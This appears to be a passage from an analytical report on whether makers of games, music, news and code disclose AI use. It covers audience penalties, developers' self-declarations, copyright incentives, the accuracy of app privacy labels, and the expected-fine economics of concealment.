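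*Creativity and aesthetic evaluation of AI-generated artworks*, a review, describes two common designs for such tests. Some researchers compare an AI label with no information about the artist, while others compare it with a human label. In the second design, part of the gap could come from people rating work higher because it is labelled human. The developers of *The Ferry House* are choosing between admitting AI use in their backgrounds and saying nothing, so an experiment that compares "AI" with "human" may overstate how much they would lose by admitting it.

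Makers who used only a little AI can still face the penalty. Sahebi, Formosa and Bankins tested 547 people's reactions to written messages and found an "AI penalty" for AI-assisted text as well as for text written wholly by AI. Even when a writer chooses "assist" over "auto", some readers may react mainly to the mention of AI.

### Where the penalty is small or absent

In music, the penalty depends on the genre. *Human–AI emotional resonance in generative music*, a short review, describes an experiment in which listeners heard the same recordings credited to a human or an AI composer. The AI credit reduced liking for classical pieces that sounded human, but didn't do so consistently for electronic music. Listeners may mind AI less in genres where they already expect machines.

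*Is there a “mind” behind the music?* found that crediting music to AI can also suppress the stories listeners imagine as they hear it. The study opens with the Velvet Sundown, an AI-generated band that had more than a million monthly listeners on Spotify in 2025. The band's profile calls it a "synthetic music project", but listeners have to click on the album cover to read that, so its popularity isn't good evidence that they don't care whether music is AI-generated.

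For news, the length of the disclosure seems to matter. In *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026), readers who saw a one-line note about AI gave similar trust scores to readers who saw no note and subscribed at similar rates, though this doesn't prove that a short note does no harm. A detailed disclosure lowered both. Readers checked an article's sources most often when the disclosure was detailed and least often when there was none. These findings suggest an awkward choice for label designers, because a label detailed enough to tell a Japanese player that nobody had checked the translation might also make the whole game look worse.

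Review scores on Steam are harder to interpret than these experiments. A developer who generates artwork to save money may also spend less on testing, so poor scores for games with an AI disclosure could reflect the label, the artwork or the bugs. Comparing reviews of one game before and after its disclosure appeared would be fairer, but it wouldn't work well for *Call of Duty: Black Ops 6*. Players had spotted its zombie Santa before the disclosure appeared, so many reviewers may already have known about the AI.

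### Why programmers declare, or don't

Programmers have reasons to declare AI use that have little to do with buyers. In *On Developers' Self-Declaration of AI-Generated Code*, Kashif, Liang and Tahir (2025) collected 613 code files with developers' comments saying that AI had produced some of the code. They also surveyed 111 developers who used AI coding tools. Of these, 15 always declared AI code, 70 sometimes did and 26 never did.

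The most common reason for declaring AI use, which 28 developers gave, was to keep track of the code for later review and debugging. One explained that if something went wrong, the comment would show which code to check first. Another 23 mentioned transparency, accountability or ethics. In the comments in the 613 files, some developers included the prompt or a link to the chatbot conversation, 48 said a person had modified the code, and 62 warned that it might contain errors.

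Developers who didn't declare mostly thought there was no need. Thirteen said they had changed the code so much that it had become their own work, and another 13 thought a declaration unnecessary, including one who said they didn't declare a spell-checker either. Six gave other reasons, such as laziness, the lack of a rule at work, or employers who discouraged declarations over security and legal worries. Fear of other programmers' reactions wasn't one of the main reasons, although some Linux contributors gave it as a reason for leaving out their tag.

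The survey probably makes declaring look more common than it is. Kashif and colleagues recruited some participants from the projects where they had found the comments, and others through their own contacts and social media. The answers also date from autumn 2024, before most projects had an AI policy.

In *The AI Attribution Paradox*, Kraishan (2025) studied how programmers react when other developers declare AI use, using 14,300 GitHub commits from 2023 to 2025. In 29.5% of the commits, the developer clearly credited AI with producing or helping with the work. Another 64.8% only mentioned an AI tool, for example in a note about adding support for GitHub's Copilot. Kraishan found nearly all the commits by searching for the names of AI tools, so developers who used AI without saying so are missing. The study's headline figure of 95.2% "AI usage" therefore can't show how many programmers use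 AI.

The share with a clear credit was 80.5% for Claude and 9.0% for Copilot. Kraishan suggests that each tool has its own culture, and that Anthropic's emphasis on transparency influences Claude's users. A simpler explanation is that Claude Code can write the credit itself. A developer who leaves that setting on declares AI use without weighing the possible drawbacks.

For 3,239 of the commits, Kraishan could also examine the discussion among reviewers:

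| | AI clearly credited | AI tool only mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| Comments per proposed change | 3.68 | 3.05 |
| Share of comments that contained a question | 38.4% | 31.2% |
| Average tone, from −1 (negative) to +1 (positive) | −0.040 | −0.021 |

The number of formal reviews didn't differ significantly. Crediting AI brought a few more questions but no sign of hostility. The measure of tone is crude, since it counts words such as "bug" as negative even when a reviewer uses them politely.

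This comparison doesn't show whether developers are better off hiding their AI use. The second group is mostly people who were writing about AI tools, but a useful comparison group would be people who had used AI without saying so. Developers who expected a hostile reaction may also have left out the credit, which would make the reaction look milder than it would be if everyone gave credit. The description of the sample is also inconsistent. Kraishan reports keeping only repositories with at least 100 stars, GitHub's equivalent of likes, but the published breakdown puts 92.8% of the commits in repositories with fewer.

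Even so, programmers may react more mildly than readers do, since they can test the code and mostly want it to work.

### The copyright motive

Noti-Victor (2025) argues in *Regulating Hidden AI Authorship* that US copyright law gives makers of art and entertainment a further reason to hide AI use. Copyright protects only human authorship, so much AI-generated material falls into the public domain, where anyone may copy it. A producer who declares that AI made a work may therefore lose the exclusive right to sell it.

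The Copyright Office has already applied this rule to a comic book, *Zarya of the Dawn*. It decided that copyright did not protect the AI-generated pictures, but that the book as a whole could have a "thin" copyright as a compilation. The Office has also begun to publish searchable registrations that state which parts AI produced, so what a maker tells the Office about AI use can become public.

If the developers of *The Ferry House* registered the game and disclaimed the harbour pictures, a competitor could look up the entry and learn that the backgrounds were free to copy. This motive for not declaring AI use is strongest for a large studio that earns money by licensing its characters, and much weaker for two people who would never sue anyone.

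In June 2023, a director and executive producer of Marvel's series *Secret Invasion* revealed that AI had generated the images in its opening credits. Critics called this unethical and lazy, and Marvel responded by stressing that AI was only one of the artists' tools. After seeing this reaction, another studio might reasonably have decided not to disclose its own use of AI.

Noti-Victor thinks that hidden AI authorship harms audiences, because many people care whether a person made a work and because art depends partly on a connection between people. The article considers several remedies:

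- The industry could track the origin of works or certify them itself.
- Legislators could require disclosure.
- The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, could act against sellers who mislead buyers by leaving out a work's origin.
- Courts could apply the doctrine of copyright misuse to owners who claim AI material as their own.
- Artists could use trademark law and the right of publicity against works that imitate their voice or likeness.

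The doctrine of copyright misuse would change the incentive to hide AI use most directly. At present, a producer who claims a whole work as human-made risks little and may gain a full copyright. Under Noti-Victor's proposal, a court that found misuse would stop the owner from enforcing copyright even in the parts that people had made. A studio that hid a few generated pictures in a comic could then be unable to enforce its rights over any of it.

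But this remedy requires a lawsuit and someone who can prove the AI use. The person most likely to raise the issue is a defendant whom the producer has accused of copying. A court could order the producer to hand over project files, so the defendant has a better chance than an ordinary buyer of finding out whether AI was used. A producer who never sues, or who kept no files, faces less risk.

### Where honesty pays

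Makers benefit most reliably from declaring AI use when the person reading the label can use the information. A programmer who marks generated code makes her own later debugging easier, and a reviewer who knows about it can look for the mistakes such code tends to contain. Neither benefit depends on buyers assuming the worst about unlabelled work. Makers also benefit from declaring when they could be penalised for not doing so, as contributors to Deno and creators on YouTube can be.

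Makers who used no AI gain from declaring it whenever buyers believe them, which is why some will pay for a human-made mark. Rewarding other makers just for completing a store's AI form would not encourage them to be honest. If the store gave every maker who completed the form an extra $1 a copy, those who falsely declared "0%" would get the dollar too, and the 75% maker in the first example would still make $2.50 more by lying. A search filter that hid games declared as using AI would give makers another reason to lie, because it would hide only the games of honest makers. The store could do better by ranking declared games no lower than others and punishing makers whose labels it finds to be false.

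Whether the developers of *The Ferry House* would gain by declaring AI use depends on the part of the game. Players may well recognise the backgrounds as generated, so hiding that would be risky. A note about the unchecked Japanese could spare some buyers disappointment and the developers some refunds. If AI had also written the English script and the developers had edited it well, they would have much less reason to declare it. Few players would be likely to find out, and those who most wanted a human writer would be the most likely to decide against buying the game if told.

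## Whether a legal duty makes self-declarations accurate

A writer who gains nothing by admitting that AI wrote her script might still admit it if she faced a fine for lying. Food law is a limited guide to how well this would work, because a laboratory can test what is in a soup but can't test whether AI wrote a script. Two compulsory declarations about software are closer comparisons, because both have relied on the maker's word. App developers have to state what personal data their apps collect, and until January 2026 companies that sold software to the US government had to state that they had developed it securely.

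### What app developers fill in

Apple introduced privacy labels in December 2020, and Google followed with its Data Safety section in 2022. Both companies adopted researchers' proposal to summarise privacy policies in the style of a nutrition panel.

On Google's form, a developer ticks every type of data that the app collects or shares with other companies, such as approximate location or credit score, and states what the data is for and whether users can refuse (Khedkar, Soliman and Schlichtig, 2026, *Challenges in Android Data Disclosure*). Apple's label is similar, but it also separates data that companies use to track people across other apps from data they only link to a person's identity. On both forms the developer answers for everything in the app, including code from advertising and analytics companies that she may never have read.

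Apple does not validate the labels, according to *Honesty is the Best Policy* (Ali, Balash and colleagues, 2024). Google reviews the form before approving an app, and *KeyDroid* (2025) notes that Google can block updates or remove the app if it finds discrepancies. It is unclear how often Google does so. For *See No Evil*, a Mozilla Foundation report, Stopper and Caltrider (2023) asked Google how many apps it had checked against their privacy policies and how many it had acted against. Google gave no numbers and replied that developers alone were responsible for accuracy.

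The duty raised coverage slowly. Google's deadline for the form was 20 July 2022. *Unpacking Privacy Labels* (Khandelwal, Nayak and colleagues, 2023) examined 1.1 million Android apps with at least 1,000 downloads and found that only 46.8% had a label in May 2023. The share rose from 39% among the least downloaded apps to 100% among those with more than ten billion downloads. Google blocks new apps and updates until the developer completes the form, but this gives developers no reason to complete it for apps they no longer update.

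### How often the labels are wrong

Unlike most AI use, an app's data collection can be detected by outsiders, who can run the app and record what it sends over the internet. *Lalaine* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2022) did this automatically for 5,102 iPhone apps and found errors in the labels of 3,423. Most of these labels left out data that the app was sending.

That 67% isn't an estimate for the whole App Store, because the researchers chose apps that were likely to have problems, such as those whose labels already conflicted with their privacy policies. Their system also found only 61% of the errors that people found when they explored a sample of apps by hand, partly because it couldn't get past login screens. *Comparing Privacy Label Disclosures* (Rodriguez, Jain and colleagues, 2023) reports that at least 276 (16%) of the 1,687 iPhone apps tested sent undeclared data. *Abandon All Hope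 Ye Who Enter Here* (Arkalakis, Diamantaris and colleagues, 2024) ran nearly 5,000 Android apps and compared their behaviour with their labels.

Other researchers have compared labels with privacy policies, which takes less work but shows only whether a developer's two statements agree. Stopper and Caltrider graded 40 of the most popular Android apps this way. A Google spokesperson told The Record that their report conflated company-wide policies with declarations about single apps. *Minecraft*, for example, linked to Microsoft's general privacy statement, so a practice described there but missing from the label might have concerned another Microsoft product.

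Silva, Denipitiyage and colleagues (2026), in *PrivPRISM*, and Khatun and Bello (2026), in *Disclosure Divergence*, have since used language models to read thousands of policies.

A third method compares the labels that the same app carries in the two stores. Rodriguez and colleagues did this for 822 apps. *Comparing Privacy Labels of Applications in Android and iOS*, by Khandelwal, Nayak and colleagues, covers about 100,000. Its summary gives the share of apps whose labels differed as at least 60%, but its introduction gives 51.5%.

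| Audit | Apps | Compared the label with | Apps with a mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xiao and colleagues | 5,102 iPhone apps | Data the app sent | 67% |
| Arkalakis and colleagues | Nearly 5,000 Android apps | The app's behaviour | 81% |
| Stopper and Caltrider | 40 Android apps | Privacy policy | Nearly 80% |
| Silva and colleagues | 7,770 Android games | Privacy policy | 53% |
| Silva and colleagues | 1,711 other Android apps | Privacy policy | 61% |
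| Khatun and Bello | 6,051 Android apps | Privacy policy | Over 90% |
| Rodriguez and colleagues | 822 apps | Label in the other store | 66.5% |

The percentages aren't directly comparable. Khatun and Bello counted an app as mismatched if its label and policy differed on any of 14 categories of data. If their language model had misread 5% of the categories at random, about half of all consistent apps would have shown at least one mismatch. Their figures for single entries are more informative. About a third of the entries didn't match, and Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.31 for data collection and 0.16 for data sharing.

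The comparison between stores has a different weakness. Apple and Google define their terms differently, so an honest developer could give the two stores different answers. But the differing definitions probably don't explain all of the disagreement. Of 503 apps that declared data collection in both stores, only 16 gave matching answers on every type of data that Rodriguez and colleagues could compare.

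The errors are more often omissions than overstatements. For data sharing, Khatun and Bello found that the label omitted something in the policy in 26% of entries, and the policy omitted something in the label in 5%. Silva and colleagues also examined the games' code, and found that the privacy policies covered 66.8% of the sensitive data that the code might request, while the labels covered 36.4%.

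### Mistakes and lies

Many developers don't understand the form, so an omission isn't necessarily deliberate, even though a developer may win more users by appearing to collect less. *Data Safety vs. App Privacy* (2023) lists common errors that earlier research had identified among iPhone developers: misunderstanding the phrase "Data Linked to You", forgetting data they had collected, underestimating what other companies' code did, and misreporting data that never left the phone. In *Understanding Challenges for Developers to Create Accurate Privacy Nutrition Labels*, Li, Reiman and colleagues (2022) watched 12 iPhone developers fill in labels for their own apps. Lorrie Cranor, who worked on that study, wrote in Communications of the ACM that some developers may misrepresent their practices on purpose, but that even those who try to be accurate have trouble.

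In their study of Google's form, Khandelwal and colleagues emailed Android developers and analysed 225 of the replies. Of the developers who wrote that they collected no data, 41% had a label stating that they did. Some of these labels may have been right and the emails wrong, because several developers thought data gathered by an analytics company didn't count. One team ticked the wrong box because an administrator didn't know the word "ephemerally".

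Other developers deliberately over-declared because they had noticed that Google objected when they left out data their apps collected, but not when they declared data their apps didn't collect. One developer listed phone numbers, which the app never asked for, explaining that "it is safe to declare all possible data collected". Declarations for more than 3,500 apps listed at least six of the seven possible purposes for every type of data they included.

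Khedkar and colleagues surveyed 41 Android developers in 2024. The developers were generally confident that they knew what data their apps collected, but much less sure how to sort that data into Google's categories, and 15 didn't try.

Instructions from other companies can make labels less accurate. Xiao and colleagues examined 18 guides in which the makers of popular advertising, analytics and messaging code told developers what to declare. Fourteen were incomplete, wrong or vague, so a developer who followed them could publish a false label. The makers of *The Ferry House* would have the same problem if they bought a pack of sound effects whose seller had wrongly described it as made without AI.

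An app for a trade union's members sent social security numbers to a notification service without declaring it. The service receives such information only if the app's developer chooses to send it, so hidden code can't explain the omission. Xiao and colleagues also found 169 apps that passed sensitive data through the phone's web browser, where Apple's rules might not require them to declare it.

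Alsahdi, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Because I didn’t touch these and even don’t know why I should*, attribute inaccurate Apple labels more to uncertainty than to intent. Their evidence includes interviews with 19 developers, who would be unlikely to tell a researcher if they had lied on a label. Still, neglect explains much of the inaccuracy. Fewer than 6% of the 926,240 apps they tracked had changed their labels over four years, although developers often add or remove advertising and other features.

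Most false privacy labels are probably mistakes, though no study can reliably estimate how many are lies. A legal duty with a larger fine would make developers take more care, but it wouldn't give them any more information about what an advertising company's code does.

### The US government's software form

Inside Government Contracts, a blog by the law firm Covington, reports that in September 2022 the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) told federal agencies to obtain signed statements from their software suppliers that they followed official guidance on secure development. A standard form for this appeared in March 2024. If a supplier couldn't sign, the agency had to ask OMB for more time in order to keep using the product.

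The form covered practices such as protecting the systems used to build software and checking for security flaws. A company only had to state that it followed them. According to SAFECode, a software industry association, companies didn't have to produce a document describing their process or the evidence for it.

A supplier that knowingly signed a false declaration to a federal agency could be committing a crime, and if it used the declaration to get paid, the government could recover three times its losses under the False Claims Act. The Act also lets private individuals sue on the government's behalf and keep part of the money. An engineer who knew that her employer had skipped its security checks therefore had a financial reason to report it. A former artist at a game studio has no such incentive to report a false AI label on Steam.

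On 23 January 2026 OMB cancelled the requirement, though agencies may still use the form. OMB's director, Russell Vought, described the old rules as "unproven and burdensome software accounting processes that prioritized compliance over genuine security investments". According to Mayer Brown's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Memoranda*, OMB also complained that the rules neglected insecure hardware and diverted agencies from setting requirements to suit their own needs.

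SAFECode replied that it hadn't found the form "especially burdensome". It argued that any company with a mature security programme would almost certainly meet the requirements already, that one signature was valid for the whole government, and that the form gave agencies with few experts a common baseline. If each agency now writes its own form, SAFECode expects paperwork to take up time that suppliers could have spent on security. This is a good argument about the burden on established companies, but a small supplier without a mature programme may have found the form much harder to sign.

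Neither side offered evidence on whether the signed forms were accurate, and no published audit appears to have compared them with what suppliers did. OMB was therefore right to call the process unproven, but nobody had shown that it failed either. The standard form had been in use for less than two years.

### When concealment pays

The two schemes had different weaknesses, and an AI label could have both:

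| | Can an outsider find a false statement? | What can happen to the maker? | Is the question clear? |
|---|---|---|---|
| App privacy labels | Often, by running the app | Google may require a correction, block updates or remove the app | No, especially for other companies' code |
| US software form | Rarely, without the supplier's records | Prosecution or triple damages for a knowing falsehood | Fairly, for a company with a security programme |
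| AI label on a game | Only if the maker left traces | The store can refuse to sell the game | For a generated picture, yes; for edited text, often not |

Privacy labels show that making false statements detectable is not enough to deter them. Researchers have exposed thousands, but a developer has little to fear unless the store also checks the labels and acts on what it finds.

A simple sum shows how the chance of discovery and the size of the fine work together. Suppose that hiding AI use is worth $1,000 to a maker and that the fine for hiding it is $10,000. Concealment pays if:

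```
chance of being caught × $10,000 < $1,000
```

The break-even point is a 10% chance of being caught. At 5%, the expected fine is $500 and the maker gains $500 on average. At 20%, the expected fine is $2,000 and she would do better to declare. If the authorities also took back the $1,000, the break-even point would fall to about 9%.

Suppose a self-published novelist carefully edits a chatbot's draft and gains $1,000 by concealing that she used one. If the fine is $10,000 and her chance of being caught is 1%, her expected fine is $100. The fine would have to exceed $100,000 before she could expect to lose money by concealing it. Few courts would impose that on someone who had gained $1,000, and she probably couldn't pay it.

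A regulator could instead raise her chance of being caught. If an audit detected a false declaration half the time, the regulator would have to audit one book in five to give her a 10% chance of being caught. At $500 an audit, the cost assumed earlier for certifying a novel, auditing would cost an average of $100 for every book on sale, including those with accurate declarations.

Small makers may also face much smaller fines than the one in this example. The EU caps the fine at €1,500 for a business with a turnover of €50,000. If such a business gained €1,000 from concealment, it would profit on average unless its chance of being caught was above 67%.

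A major record label has more to gain and more ways to be found out. Suppose it hides AI use on 200 tracks, each worth $1,000 in the same way, and each has a separate 1% chance of exposure. The chance that at least one comes to light is about 87%. What the label risks then depends on how the rule is written:

| Case | Gain from concealment | Expected fine |
|---|---|---|
| One self-published book | $1,000 | $100 |
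| 200 tracks, with a single fine for the company | $200,000 | About $8,700 |
| 200 tracks, with a fine for each track exposed | $200,000 | $20,000 |
| 200 tracks, where one exposure leads to an audit that finds them all | $200,000 | About $1.7 million |

Only the last rule would deter the label. It is also easier to apply to a label than to a novelist, who may have worked alone on one laptop. An auditor could compare the label's contracts, payments to musicians and recording files, and question several people who had worked on each track. But Apple announced no penalty for false declarations when it introduced its AI tags for music in March.

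This calculation leaves out embarrassment, which could cost a famous singer far more than $10,000. It also applies only to makers who know their label is false. Someone who has misread the form isn't weighing a gain against a fine, and a heavier fine may lead her to tick every box, as some Android developers did. A store that punished missing AI declarations but never unnecessary ones would encourage the same response, and players would learn less from a "yes".

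### Enforcement of AI labels so far

It is unclear whether any regulator had fined a maker for a missing or false AI label by early December 2026. Most of these duties are less than a year old, and China punishes breaches under other laws, which makes cases harder to count.

Platforms have been much more active, but the removals they report to the EU under "synthetic media" aren't limited to labelling violations, so the figures don't show how many uploaders had a post removed for failing to declare AI use.

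Valve kept *Call of Duty: Black Ops 6* and *The Alters* on sale after players found undeclared AI in them.
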